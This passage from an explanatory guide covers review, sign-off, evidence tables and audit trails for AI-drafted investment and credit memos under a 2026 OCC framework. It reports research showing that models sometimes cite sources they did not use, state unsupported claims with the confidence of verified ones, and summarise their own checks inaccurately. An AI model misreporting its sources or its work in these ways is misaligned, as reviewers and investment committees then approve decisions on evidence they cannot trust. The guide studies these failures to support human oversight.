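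The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC wrote it for its examiners, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may still refer to it when they visit. A bank therefore has good reason to read it as a list of questions it might have to answer. The bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. It does not cover the fund buying the manufacturer, though the fund can still use the framework's ideas.

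The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column, which are not the OCC's, apply the pillars to a credit memo.

| Pillar | Components | A question about a credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the system write the recommendation, or only the description of the borrower? |
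| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does the bank lose if the memo is wrong? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who checks the memo before the loan officer uses it? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is accountable for the system, and who hears about its errors? |
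| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank find every memo that a faulty version drafted? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What would convince someone who was not there? |

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. Its method for ranking individual uses has seven factors, by Steptoe's count: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance includes whether the bank relies on its own model or a supplier's. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), an output is explainable if someone can trace it to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling a rejected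 borrower the reason for the rejection. Explainability is close to traceability, but a memo can cite a page for every figure and still offer no such rationale.

The factors lead to four illustrative tiers. Jones Day describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the highest, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting, the assessment of a borrower's risk, in Tier 2. The OCC requires no set formula or controls for any tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Two banks could therefore put the same drafting system in different tiers without breaking a rule.

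### Whether a committee memo is low risk

A firm that wants to treat memo drafting as low risk can cite the OCC's framework, which says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A memo is an internal document, and writing one doesn't initiate a transaction. Several experienced people have to agree before the fund pays anything.

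But the OCC makes this comparison to show that technical sophistication is a poor measure of risk. It does not put all drafting in the lowest tier. An agent that can refund customers up to $50 has authority to initiate transactions, but it would have to make more than 8,000 wrong refunds to cost as much as a 1% mistake in the price of the manufacturer's stake.

The memo also has trouble meeting the two conditions for Tier 4. The data room is full of confidential accounts and contracts, so the firm would have to argue that a system can read them without "exposing" them. Human control looks easier to show because the committee decides, but its members mostly work from the memo, so the model supplies much of the information they would need to overrule it. They can reject a multiple of 10 as too high because they have seen other deals, but they have no particular reason to doubt an EBITDA of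 $12.6m.

AI-assisted underwriting, the OCC's Tier 2 example, is a much closer match for a bank's credit memo. It matches a fund's memo less well, and the OCC may have been thinking mainly of consumer loans. But a $40.3m purchase that the fund cannot easily undo does not seem safer than a loan, so a memo for an investment committee should count as high risk, one step below a system that commits the money itself.

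Documents can also move up this scale without anyone noticing. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's caution that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "decision-relevant". Suppose an associate uses an approved research tool to summarise the manufacturer's leases for her own reference, then pastes two sentences of the summary into the memo a week later. The tool and its permissions have not changed, but the committee may now rely on sentences that nobody has checked.

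The OCC suggests that banks state a system's limits in testable terms, and that they may treat activity outside those limits as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. "Nothing from the research tool enters a committee document without the review that the document itself gets" is a better limit than "The tool supports research," which is not testable because almost any use would satisfy it. An auditor can check the first limit by comparing the memo with the tool's saved output.

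For the fund, the minimum depths might look like this:

| Document | What depends on it | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of industry news for one analyst | Some of the analyst's time | The analyst opens the source of anything she repeats |
| Screening note on a company | Whether the team pays for due diligence or drops the deal | A colleague checks the figures behind the verdict, and someone rereads a sample of the rejected deals |
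| Memo on the manufacturer | $40.3m, probably for years | An independent reviewer checks every fact and calculation in the data room and challenges the estimates; three people sign |
| Email offering the seller a price | A bid that the seller may accept | A person approves each email before it goes out |

The email needs a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves it before it is sent. Under what the OCC calls human-on-the-loop control, a person monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. That may suit fraud alerts, but the person monitoring the email could notice a wrong bid too late, after the seller has read it.

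### Who signs, and what they attest

The OCC's own framework contains an unintended example of a sign-off with too little detail. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The disclosure is welcome, but a reader can't tell from it who the person was, which parts the AI drafted or what the review involved. This may be enough for an examiner's handbook, but a committee about to spend $40.3m needs to know all three.

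Naming a reviewer is not enough. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output, and warns that clicking a button does not necessarily amount to oversight. Capacity is the easiest of these to check afterwards. If the firm promises ten hours of review for each memo, one reviewer can sign at most four in a 40-hour week. If the log shows that one reviewer signed fifteen in a week, most of those reviews were much shorter than promised.

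It helps to split the sign-off among three people. The preparer runs the drafting system and is responsible for its inputs. The reviewer, who took no part in the drafting, checks the memo against its sources and challenges its reasoning. The approver then decides whether the memo is fit to go to the committee. The firm should keep this decision separate from the committee's decision on the investment. Otherwise someone may later treat a decision to invest as proof that the figures were right.

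The split is meant to produce effective challenge, which is critical review by informed people with enough independence and authority to force a change. Independence is partly financial, because a colleague who never touched the draft still has a reason to let a doubtful figure pass if their bonus depends on closing the deal. A small firm can borrow a reviewer from another deal team or pay an outside accountant. If it still has to combine two roles, it should combine reviewer and approver, so that someone other than the preparer always opens the sources.

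Each person should attest to what they did, because nobody can honestly sign that a memo with 120 claims is accurate when some of them are forecasts. A statement such as "I compared every revenue figure with the audited accounts" is either true or false, and an auditor can test it later. Logs of prompts and outputs, which FINRA's 2026 report mentions, also let the auditor test the preparer's statement.

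The reviewer should also be able to approve with conditions, record a disagreement or refuse. A conditional approval should name the open point, the person who will settle it, the deadline and what happens if it stays open. If the reviewer disagrees with a judgement, the committee should read the disagreement in the reviewer's own words, because the preparer has an incentive to soften it. A refusal stops the memo from going forward, and the firm should keep a record of it. Otherwise, a preparer could take the rejected memo to a more lenient reviewer, and the committee would see only the second decision.

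In the manufacturer example, suppose the memo's 120 claims are 62 observed facts, 24 calculated figures, 9 estimates, 22 inferences and 3 recommendations. A completed record, with invented names and dates, might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and purpose | Memo on buying 40% of the manufacturer for $40.3m, version 4, for the investment committee of 12 March and no other use |
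| Depth of review | High. Set on 16 February, before drafting, because of the size of the deal and the lack of a ready buyer for the stake |
| Drafted by the model | First draft of all sections except the recommendations. The model proposed the multiple of 10, and the deal team adopted it |
| Preparer: Anna Brandt, associate | "I gave the system the data room as it stood on 2 March. It could not read two scanned leases, so I read them myself. I have read the whole memo and rewrote the section on customers." |
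| Reviewer: Tom Reilly, director in another team | "I compared all 86 facts and calculated figures with the data room. 81 were right, four were wrong and one is open. I checked the four corrections in version 4. I judged the other 34 claims on the evidence given. I did not speak to customers." |
| Condition | The accounts leave a $1.4m cost out of EBITDA as a one-off. The outside accountants must confirm by 11 March that it will not recur. If they cannot, the memo goes back to Reilly and does not go to the committee |
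| Dissent | Reilly would pay 9 times EBITDA, or $35.3m for the stake. His half-page is attached unedited |
| Approver: Carol Webb, partner outside the deal team | "The review matches the depth set on 16 February. I release the memo, subject to the condition." |
| Reopens if | EBITDA changes by $0.2m or more, the price or terms change, a new document concerns the largest customer, or the fund has not signed by 30 April |

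If the cost recurs, which is still an open point, EBITDA is $11.2m, the business is worth $112.0m and the equity is worth $86.8m. The stake is then worth $34.7m, $5.6m less than the price in the memo. If Reilly is also right about the multiple, the stake is worth $30.2m, a quarter below the price. The committee would not have learned of either point from a signature alone.

A committee that learned of the model's part in a memo only after an error would have the same complaint as the Australian department that bought Deloitte's report. Telling the committee what the model drafted still has drawbacks. After a few rounds of editing, nobody can say for certain who wrote a given sentence, and members will stop reading a label that appears on every memo. Some might also mark down sound analysis because of where it came from. A useful disclosure concentrates on judgements, such as the multiple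 and the explanation for the growth in revenue. Members can't ask the model why it proposed a multiple of 10, so the record has to name people who adopted the number and can defend it.

The conditions for reopening an approval should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about them under time pressure. One condition could be a change in EBITDA, since a change of $0.2m moves the price of the stake by $0.8m, or about 2%. Changes to the drafting system are a separate matter. A bank may reassess a use of AI when something material changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Steptoe adds that new permissions can change the risk even if the model stays the same. A new model version in April would be a reason to re-examine the fund's approval of the system. It would not affect the memo on the manufacturer, because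 Reilly compared the memo with the accounts, and his comparison holds whichever model wrote it.

A fault in the system can affect earlier memos. If someone discovers that the system had been using an outdated copy of a borrower's accounts, the fund should reopen every memo that might contain the same mistake. Reopening a memo can affect the fund's later decisions about the company and who has to answer for the error, even after the fund has signed the purchase agreement.

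### A budget for the extra hours

A rough sum can show whether a deeper review is worth paying for:

expected saving = chance of a serious error × share of such errors that the extra review catches × cost of the error

Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error like the one over the $1.4m cost, which would make the fund overpay by $5.6m, and ten extra hours of review at $300 an hour catch half of these errors. The extra review then costs $3,000 per draft and saves an expected $140,000 (0.05 × 0.5 × $5.6m).

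These inputs are all estimates, but the fund doesn't need precise figures for a deal of this size. With the other figures unchanged, the review would pay for itself even if only one draft in about 930 had such an error, or if the reviewer caught just over 1% of these errors. The catch rate is the hardest input to guess, and depends on how reviewers perform.

This calculation assumes that finding the error saves the money. If the seller refuses to lower the price and the fund buys anyway, the review has saved nothing, though the committee knows about the error. If only half of the errors found lead to a better price or to the fund deciding not to buy, the expected saving falls to $70,000.

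Each additional block of review hours saves less than the one before. Suppose that each further block of ten hours catches half of the remaining errors. The second block then saves $70,000, the third $35,000, and the sixth about $4,400, which makes the sixth the last block worth its $3,000 cost. In practice the returns probably fall faster, because reading cannot reveal what the seller left out of the data room. After the first few blocks, the money may be better spent on a call to the largest customer.

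The result reverses for less costly mistakes. Under the same assumptions of 5% and one half, ten hours of review are worth the expense only if the error would cost more than $120,000. The error costs below are also assumptions.

| Document | Cost of a serious error | Expected saving from ten hours | Worth $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on the manufacturer | $5,600,000 | $140,000 | Yes |
| Credit memo for a medium-sized company | $250,000 | $6,250 | Yes |
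| Credit memo for a small business | $50,000 | $1,250 | No |
| Screening note that leads to wasted due diligence | $20,000 | $500 | No |
| News digest for an analyst | $1,000 | $25 | No |

The small-business memo is still worth some review. A half-hour check costs $150 and saves $500 on average if it catches a fifth of the serious errors. The figure for the screening note is less reliable, because it counts only bad deals that the team pursued. A note that wrongly rejects a good deal may cost the fund far more, and the fund will probably never find out.

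A bank with many small loans can also review a sample. Suppose it has 200 small-business memos, ten of which each contain a $50,000 error. Reviewing all 200 for ten hours each would cost $600,000, more than the $500,000 at stake. Reviewing ten at random would cost $30,000 and have about a 23% chance of finding at least one error. If the errors are unrelated, the sample saves $12,500 on average, which is less than it costs. If they share a cause, such as a drafting system that reads monthly figures as quarterly ones, finding one lets the bank search for the rest, and the expected saving is about $113,000 before the cost of the search. Errors from one system reading one kind of document are more likely to share a cause than errors made by 200 separate analysts.

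Some checks should be done whether or not they save money. A bank that turns down a small business may have to give it the reasons, and the OCC says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The bank has to get those reasons right even when an error would cost it less than the hour spent checking.

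## Tracing each claim to its evidence

Tom Reilly could sign that he had compared 86 facts and calculated figures with the data room because someone had already listed them in an evidence table. The table has one row for each claim in the memo, showing the claim, its kind, the evidence for it and its status. The preparer should fill it in before the review starts, so that the reviewer spends the paid hours judging evidence instead of looking for it.

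### Building the evidence table

The preparer starts by splitting sentences into separate claims. Suppose the draft reads "The company is the largest supplier in its region and has raised prices in each of the past three years without losing a major customer." This sentence makes three claims, which need a market study, price lists and customer records respectively. It also implies a fourth, that customers put up with higher prices because they have no good alternative. The committee will probably read it that way, so the fourth claim should have a row too.

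Each claim has to make sense to someone who reads it alone. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins with a citation attached to the single word "tallest". A reviewer can't check that word until the whole claim is written out, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. "Margins improved" has the same problem in a memo, so the preparer has to add which margin, whose, and between which dates.

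The kind of claim then determines what goes in the evidence column.

| Kind of claim | Evidence to attach | What a citation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | The exact passage or spreadsheet cell, with the document's version, date and page | Whether this is the right measure, and whether the source's author had an interest in it |
| Calculated figure | The formula, the rows that hold the inputs, and the result before rounding | Whether the formula suits the purpose |
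| Estimate | The comparable deals or forecasts behind it, a range, and the person who adopted it | Whether the deals are really comparable |
| Inference | The rows it rests on, the other explanations considered, and what would overturn it | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Recommendation | The rows it depends on, the price and the conditions | Whether the risk is worth taking |

A link to a 90-page set of accounts is too vague to count as evidence, because the reviewer would have to repeat the search. The version matters because sellers add and replace files while a deal is under way. If the seller uploads new accounts on 5 March, a row that cites "the accounts" no longer identifies what the preparer read. (The firm also has to keep a copy of the old file.)

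For calculations, references between rows are worth recording. If the price row lists the EBITDA row as an input, and other calculated rows list their inputs too, anyone who corrects EBITDA can find every figure that has to change with it.

No page in the data room confirms a claim that something does not exist, such as "the company faces no litigation". The best available evidence is a record of the search, listing which folders and court registers someone checked, for which names and on what date. It is more honest to write "we found no litigation", because the record supports that claim.

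A firm can borrow labels for the status column from *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports. Its citation-checking instructions allow five labels: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A claim gets "partial" if the source backs only one part of it. If nobody could open the source, the label is "insufficient material", because failing to obtain a source is not evidence against the claim.

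*CompareDR* also requires separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. If the cited page does not support a claim but a different document does, the fact is sound but the citation is still wrong. An analyst under time pressure will tend to swap in the better source without recording the error. This fixes the memo, but the firm loses a sign that its drafting system cites badly.

If a row in the table has no support, the preparer has to find evidence for the claim, delete it from the memo or reword it there, for example as "management says" or "we have assumed". The committee works from the memo, so a gap shown only in the table won't warn them. *FinNextAssist* (2026), which describes a financial research assistant, identifies the principal risk of automated analysis as unverifiable claims appearing with the same confidence as verified ones.

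An inference can be wrong even when its citation is accurate. For example, an analysis might claim that growth came from new customers and should continue. The seller's information memorandum may contain that exact sentence, so the citation would pass a check of the wording, but it shows only that the seller makes the same claim. To test the explanation, the reviewer needs revenue by customer for both years. If existing customers placed bigger orders, or if price rises account for most of the increase, the explanation is wrong even though every cited figure is right. No document can confirm that the growth will continue. The status of an inference should therefore be a named person's judgement with a reason, as in Reilly's sign-off.

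### Whether the source exists, supports the claim and was used

When a model cites a source, the source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or the model may not have used it to write the claim. The KPMG report described earlier showed that a real source can fail to support the text. It is harder to tell whether the model used the source, because the page looks the same either way.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. The citation is correct, but the document did not influence the answer, which they call post-rationalisation. Systems that add citations after drafting, as FinanceHarness can, post-rationalise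 by design.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured the behaviour with a test that Wallat and colleagues devised. They gave a small model five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. The passage that supported the answer was still there, so a model that relied on the content had no reason to change its citation.

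In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations changed in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other groups had trained further to search and answer correctly did no better overall.

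Wallat and colleagues, who tested a much larger model than Khan and Bhuyan did, estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added that control. In one variant of the test, it entirely removed an apparent effect of 79% to 90%, because the model had already cited those passages for other sentences. Khan and Bhuyan tested only one family of small models on general-knowledge questions, so their rates do not predict the rate in a credit memo.

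A reviewer who opens the cited source and finds the figure there can usually stop, however the model got the figure. Whether the model actually used that source matters more when the evidence changes. Suppose the system took the revenue of $84.0m from the seller's presentation but cited the accounts. If the seller later corrects the accounts and the fund runs the system again, the new draft may repeat the old figure and cite the corrected accounts. Citations are therefore not a reliable record of how the model produced the draft.

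### How often citations hold up

The most relevant measurements for investment memos come from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026). Four commercial research agents wrote reports on large US companies, following the structure of professional analysts' reports. One model extracted the claims, about 19 to 27 per report, and other models compared each claim with the page it cited.

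| Agent | Supported by the cited source | Not found in the cited source | Could not be checked | Numerical claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 50.2% | 61.9% |

At the same rates, between 9 and 29 of the 62 observed facts in the memo on the manufacturer would have a citation that did not support them or that nobody could check. All four agents did worse on numbers than on descriptions, which matters for the memo because it ends in a price. Gemini's reports scored highest of the four on qualities such as coherence and depth, but nearly a third of their claims lacked confirmed support.

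These agents date from 2025 and searched the open web, where pages move and change. A system that reads a fixed data room should have fewer citations that nobody can check, but it could still misread the documents it cites.

Newer models did not clearly do better in a broader test by researchers at PwC. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 130 general research questions and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reviewer who only clicks a few links and skims the pages would greatly overestimate how well these reports are supported.

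When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page views, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. They suspect that a model mixes up facts when it has to combine too many sources. If so, a fund that wants a more thorough draft may do better to ask for one section at a time, from a few named documents, although the researchers did not test this approach.

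Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant the citation to cover. It also counted a claim as a failure when the judging model was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark that supplied some of the PwC team's questions, and a best score of 65% for citation quality on another benchmark, DRACO. These figures vary too widely to replace a firm's own count, which it can get by checking a few dozen rows from its own memos against the sources.

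Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three multi-agent systems to find the step at which citations go wrong. They compared each agent's output with its input to separate the agent's own mistakes from inherited ones. A mistake could be an unsupported statement, reliance on uncited input, a missing citation or an incomplete set of citations.

Agents that extracted information from one document at a time, or summarised it, made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, summaries that combined several documents had mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. These sentences were also judged by a model, which matched the human verdict on 76% of 50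 sentences.

When Hirsch and colleagues told the final agent to avoid uncited information and gave it raw source passages instead of another agent's notes, the share of fully supported claims rose by a modest 5%. The passages also help the preparer, who can copy them straight into the evidence table. In a system like the Greek venture fund's, where the final agent works from a summary of summaries, the preparer would have to find the source passages again.

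### A correct citation for the wrong EBITDA

Version 3 of the memo on the manufacturer, the last before Reilly's corrections, based the price on "adjusted EBITDA" of $14.0m and cited the management presentation. Anna Brandt filled in the following rows for the price.

| Row | Claim in version 3 | Kind | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Adjusted EBITDA was $14.0m last year | Observed fact | Management presentation, version of 20 January, page 11 | Supported |
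| 42 | A business like this is worth 10 times EBITDA | Estimate | Prices paid in comparable deals | For the reviewer to judge |
| 43 | The business is worth $140.0m | Calculated figure | Row 41 × row 42 | Arithmetic correct |
| 44 | The equity is worth $114.8m | Calculated figure | Row 43 less net debt of $25.2m | Arithmetic correct |
| 45 | A 40% stake is worth $45.9m | Calculated figure | 40% of row 44 | Arithmetic correct |

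The citation passes all three tests because the presentation exists, page 11 gives $14.0m, and the system's log shows that the model read that page before it wrote the sentence.

Management had reached $14.0m by adding $1.4m of restructuring costs back to the $12.6m in the accounts. This can be legitimate, since a buyer should not pay less because of a cost that will never return. But the accounts show restructuring costs of about $1.4m in each of the last three years, so they are an ordinary expense that the new owners will keep paying.

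The linked page does contain the number, so checking the link could not reveal the mistake, which was using that number for the price. The word "adjusted" in row 41 contains the seller's inference that the costs are exceptional, although the row looks like an observed fact. That inference had no row of its own, so nobody had to find evidence for it.

Reilly noticed because another section of the memo gave an EBITDA margin of 15.0%, calculated from the accounts. On revenue of $84.0m, that is $12.6m. He then read the notes to the accounts for the earlier years.

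| Row | Claim in version 4 | Kind | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | EBITDA was $12.6m last year | Observed fact | Audited accounts, signed 18 February, page 9. The presentation's $14.0m is not used, because the notes show similar restructuring costs in all three years | Supported |
| 42 | A business like this is worth 10 times EBITDA | Estimate | Prices paid in comparable deals | Adopted by the deal team; Reilly prefers 9 |
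| 43 | The business is worth $126.0m | Calculated figure | Row 41 × row 42 | Recalculated |
| 44 | The equity is worth $100.8m | Calculated figure | Row 43 less net debt of $25.2m | Recalculated |
| 45 | A 40% stake is worth $40.3m | Calculated figure | 40% of row 44 | Recalculated |

Rows 41, 43, 44 and 45 are the four wrong figures in Reilly's sign-off. Together they would have led the fund to overpay by $5.6m, which is 40% of ten times $1.4m. The open condition in the sign-off concerns a different cost that also happens to be $1.4m. The accounts deduct the restructuring costs to reach $12.6m but leave out the other cost.

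Whenever a figure is "adjusted", "normalised" or "pro forma", the preparer should split it into the figure in the accounts and each adjustment, and treat every adjustment as an inference that needs evidence. Doing this would have caught the problem earlier. The preparer should also check whether the multiples from comparable deals are based on adjusted earnings, because applying those multiples to unadjusted earnings would undervalue the company.

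Filling in such a table by hand for 120 claims takes time. Three designs from the research literature automate parts of the work, but only some of them would have helped with row 41.

### Auditable by Construction

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) proposes storing a company's financial information as a graph. Finance staff first list the questions the system must answer and draw a small map of the concepts involved, such as expenses, business units and periods. A model then fills in the map with facts extracted from documents. Each link has a source, a confidence score and a type (causal, supporting or correlational). Automatic rules and human experts check the doubtful links.

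To answer a question, the software starts from the company, concept and period named in it and follows the links outwards. Causal links have a weight of 1.0, supporting links 0.6 and correlational links 0.3, and the software drops paths that become too weak. Suppose operating costs exceed the plan by $1.84m. A controller's comment that contractors became employees faster than planned could have a causal link to the overrun, while an event that merely happened in the same quarter would have a correlational link. The software returns the answer with the chain from company to filing to page to passage, and a log of the paths it rejected.

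Lunyakin tested the retrieval part against a standard keyword search on 145 questions about company filings. Both systems correctly answered a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, but the keyword search had ranked a page from Nike's filing first. Overall, 16.8% of the passages the keyword search selected were about the wrong company, compared with none of the 426 passages the graph selected. A keyword search with a filter on the company name might do just as well, and Lunyakin plans to test one.

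The graph scored 0.515 on citation F1, which is high only if a system cites most of the right passages and few wrong ones. The keyword search scored 0.463, and the difference was statistically significant. The graph was no better at answering the questions. With a small model writing the answers in both cases, the graph got 11.0% right under a strict scoring rule and the keyword search got 11.7%. When a question named a period, 20.5% of the graph's passages came from a different period, which Lunyakin concedes would be hard to defend in financial reporting.

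The test was easy in one respect because the systems searched only 189 prepared passages instead of whole filings. The most distinctive parts of the design remain untested, since the graph in the test had no causal, supporting or correlational links and no experts checked it.

For row 41, the graph would have produced a complete chain from the manufacturer to page 11 of the presentation. Lunyakin acknowledges that the design does not correct inaccuracies in the sources. The design might still have helped if the finance staff had entered EBITDA and adjusted EBITDA as separate concepts. The software could then have flagged a price that used one where the fund's method required the other, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem when drawing the map.

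### VerifiQuant

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) deals with calculated figures. Correct code can still produce a wrong price if its inputs are wrong, so the system checks whether a calculation is justified before running it. It uses a library of "contracts", which are specifications for financial formulas. Each contract contains the code for the calculation and states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, what limits those inputs must meet and which conventions could be ambiguous.

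A model first selects the contract that fits the question, or stops if none fits or the user's aim is unclear. It then matches the numbers in the text to the formula's inputs. Ordinary code checks that no input is missing and that the values are within the limits. In the contract for loans, for example, an interest rate entered as 6 instead of 0.06 stops the calculation. The model then checks whether the question leaves a declared convention open, such as whether a payment falls at the start or the end of a period. The contract's code runs only after these steps.

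When the system gives a number, it records the version of the contract, the inputs and the checks they passed. When it refuses, it records the gate, the reason and what the user should supply. A reviewer could attach the first kind of record to a calculated figure in the evidence table and use the second to explain an empty row.

Ko and colleagues wrote 80 trap questions designed to have no valid plain-number answer, because an input was missing, a limit was broken, a convention was unclear or the request was out of scope. They also used 250 sound questions.

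| System | Gave a number on trap questions | Gave a number when a convention was unclear | Correct on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved contracts, with code written by the model | 48.8% | 95% | 96.8% |
| The same, with the checks described in the prompt | 27.5% | 80% | 92.0% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 21.7% | 81.2% |

One trap question gave a share's previous price as $2.50, which implied a 6,500% gain in a week. Both other systems reported that gain every time, but VerifiQuant stopped because the contract checks for price changes above 200%.

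Because of this caution, VerifiQuant gave no number for 16% of the sound questions. It did far worse on 80 new questions that five people with finance training had labelled. It answered only 7 of the 34 that should have been answered with a number, mostly because it found no suitable contract. It wrongly gave a number for four of the other 46, compared with six for the system with the checks in its prompt, but that difference is too small to mean much. A fund would have to write contracts for its own formulas before VerifiQuant was of much use.

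A contract for calculating the price of a stake would have accepted row 41 and returned $45.9m, because all the inputs were present and $14.0m is a plausible EBITDA. Ko and colleagues point out that a contract accepts a wrong value if it is within the limits. The fund could, however, declare the choice between reported and adjusted EBITDA as a convention that must be settled first, so that the system stops and asks which to use. That gate depends on a model's judgement, and it let through about one trap in five. The system also does not check at runtime that the contracts are right, and a model wrote all 250 used in the experiment.

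### LEDGER

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) starts from the agent's work instead of the documents. Its software runs beside an agent and saves a plain record of its messages, tool calls, results and references to files. A second model then groups the records into units, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result.

The same model draws six types of links between these items. An action can use one file and produce another, and a later test can check the result. An item can also set the context for a step, inform it, or support a conclusion. A reviewer can start from a conclusion, follow the links back to the table or file that supports it, and open the original record of the command that created that evidence.

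Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two tasks, neither of them financial. In an analysis of air-quality data, the agent's first script failed because a software package was missing. The graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the final charts, next to a table of missing data. In a programming task, the agent wrote a function that passed its tests, and only afterwards looked into how the function should handle missing points in a network, then added a safeguard and another test. The agent's closing message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which behaviour each test had covered.

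That distinction would have been useful in the manufacturer's case. A closing message such as "I checked the price" could mean that the agent had multiplied the same $14.0m by ten again. In the graph, Reilly could have looked for a link between the price and the audited accounts, found none, and opened the accounts himself. Of the three designs, only LEDGER could have led him to the accounts even if nobody had foreseen the problem with adjusted earnings.

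This design also has the least evidence behind it. Kim and colleagues report no error rates and did not test whether reviewers find more mistakes with the graph than without it. They warn that the model's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the raw records visible. A missing link to the accounts could mean that the agent never opened them, or that the second model failed to draw the link. Reilly would have to search the raw records before telling the deal team that the agent had not opened the accounts.

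## Keeping a record from which the draft can be reconstructed

The evidence table for the manufacturer links an EBITDA of $12.6m to the audited accounts. Suppose the investment has gone badly two years later, and the fund's investors ask how an earlier draft came to use $14.0m, who noticed, and what the committee heard about it. The table describes only the final memo, so the firm will also need records it saved during the work to answer these questions.

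| What to keep | Example from the deal | What would be hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source snapshots | The data room's files as they stood on 2 March | Whether the seller changed a file after the model read it |
| Prompts | The full text sent to the model, including standing instructions | Whether someone asked for a favourable draft |
| Retrieved passages | Page 11 of the management presentation | Whether the model ever received the audited figure |
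| Tool calls | The multiplication of $14.0m by 10, with inputs, result and any errors | Which EBITDA the calculation used |
| Model and settings | The model's version, the service that ran it and the settings sent | Which other memos a faulty version drafted |
| Every draft | Versions 1 to 4, and any abandoned runs | Whether the team reran the system until it recommended buying |
| Human edits | Anna Brandt's rewritten section on customers | Who wrote a disputed sentence |
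| Review comments | Tom Reilly's note on the restructuring costs | What the reviewer objected to, and how the deal team replied |
| Approvals | Carol Webb's release of version 4, with its condition | Which version her signature covers |

A firm can log all of this and still record it incorrectly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a method for recording and rerunning financial agents, and reports faults in the study's own logs. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a setting that the software had never sent. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the records don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. When the decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the tools' results empty. A firm should therefore save the request as sent and the answer as received,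 along with its software's interpretation of them. It should also keep failed attempts, since a later success can hide them.

### The design of an audit trail

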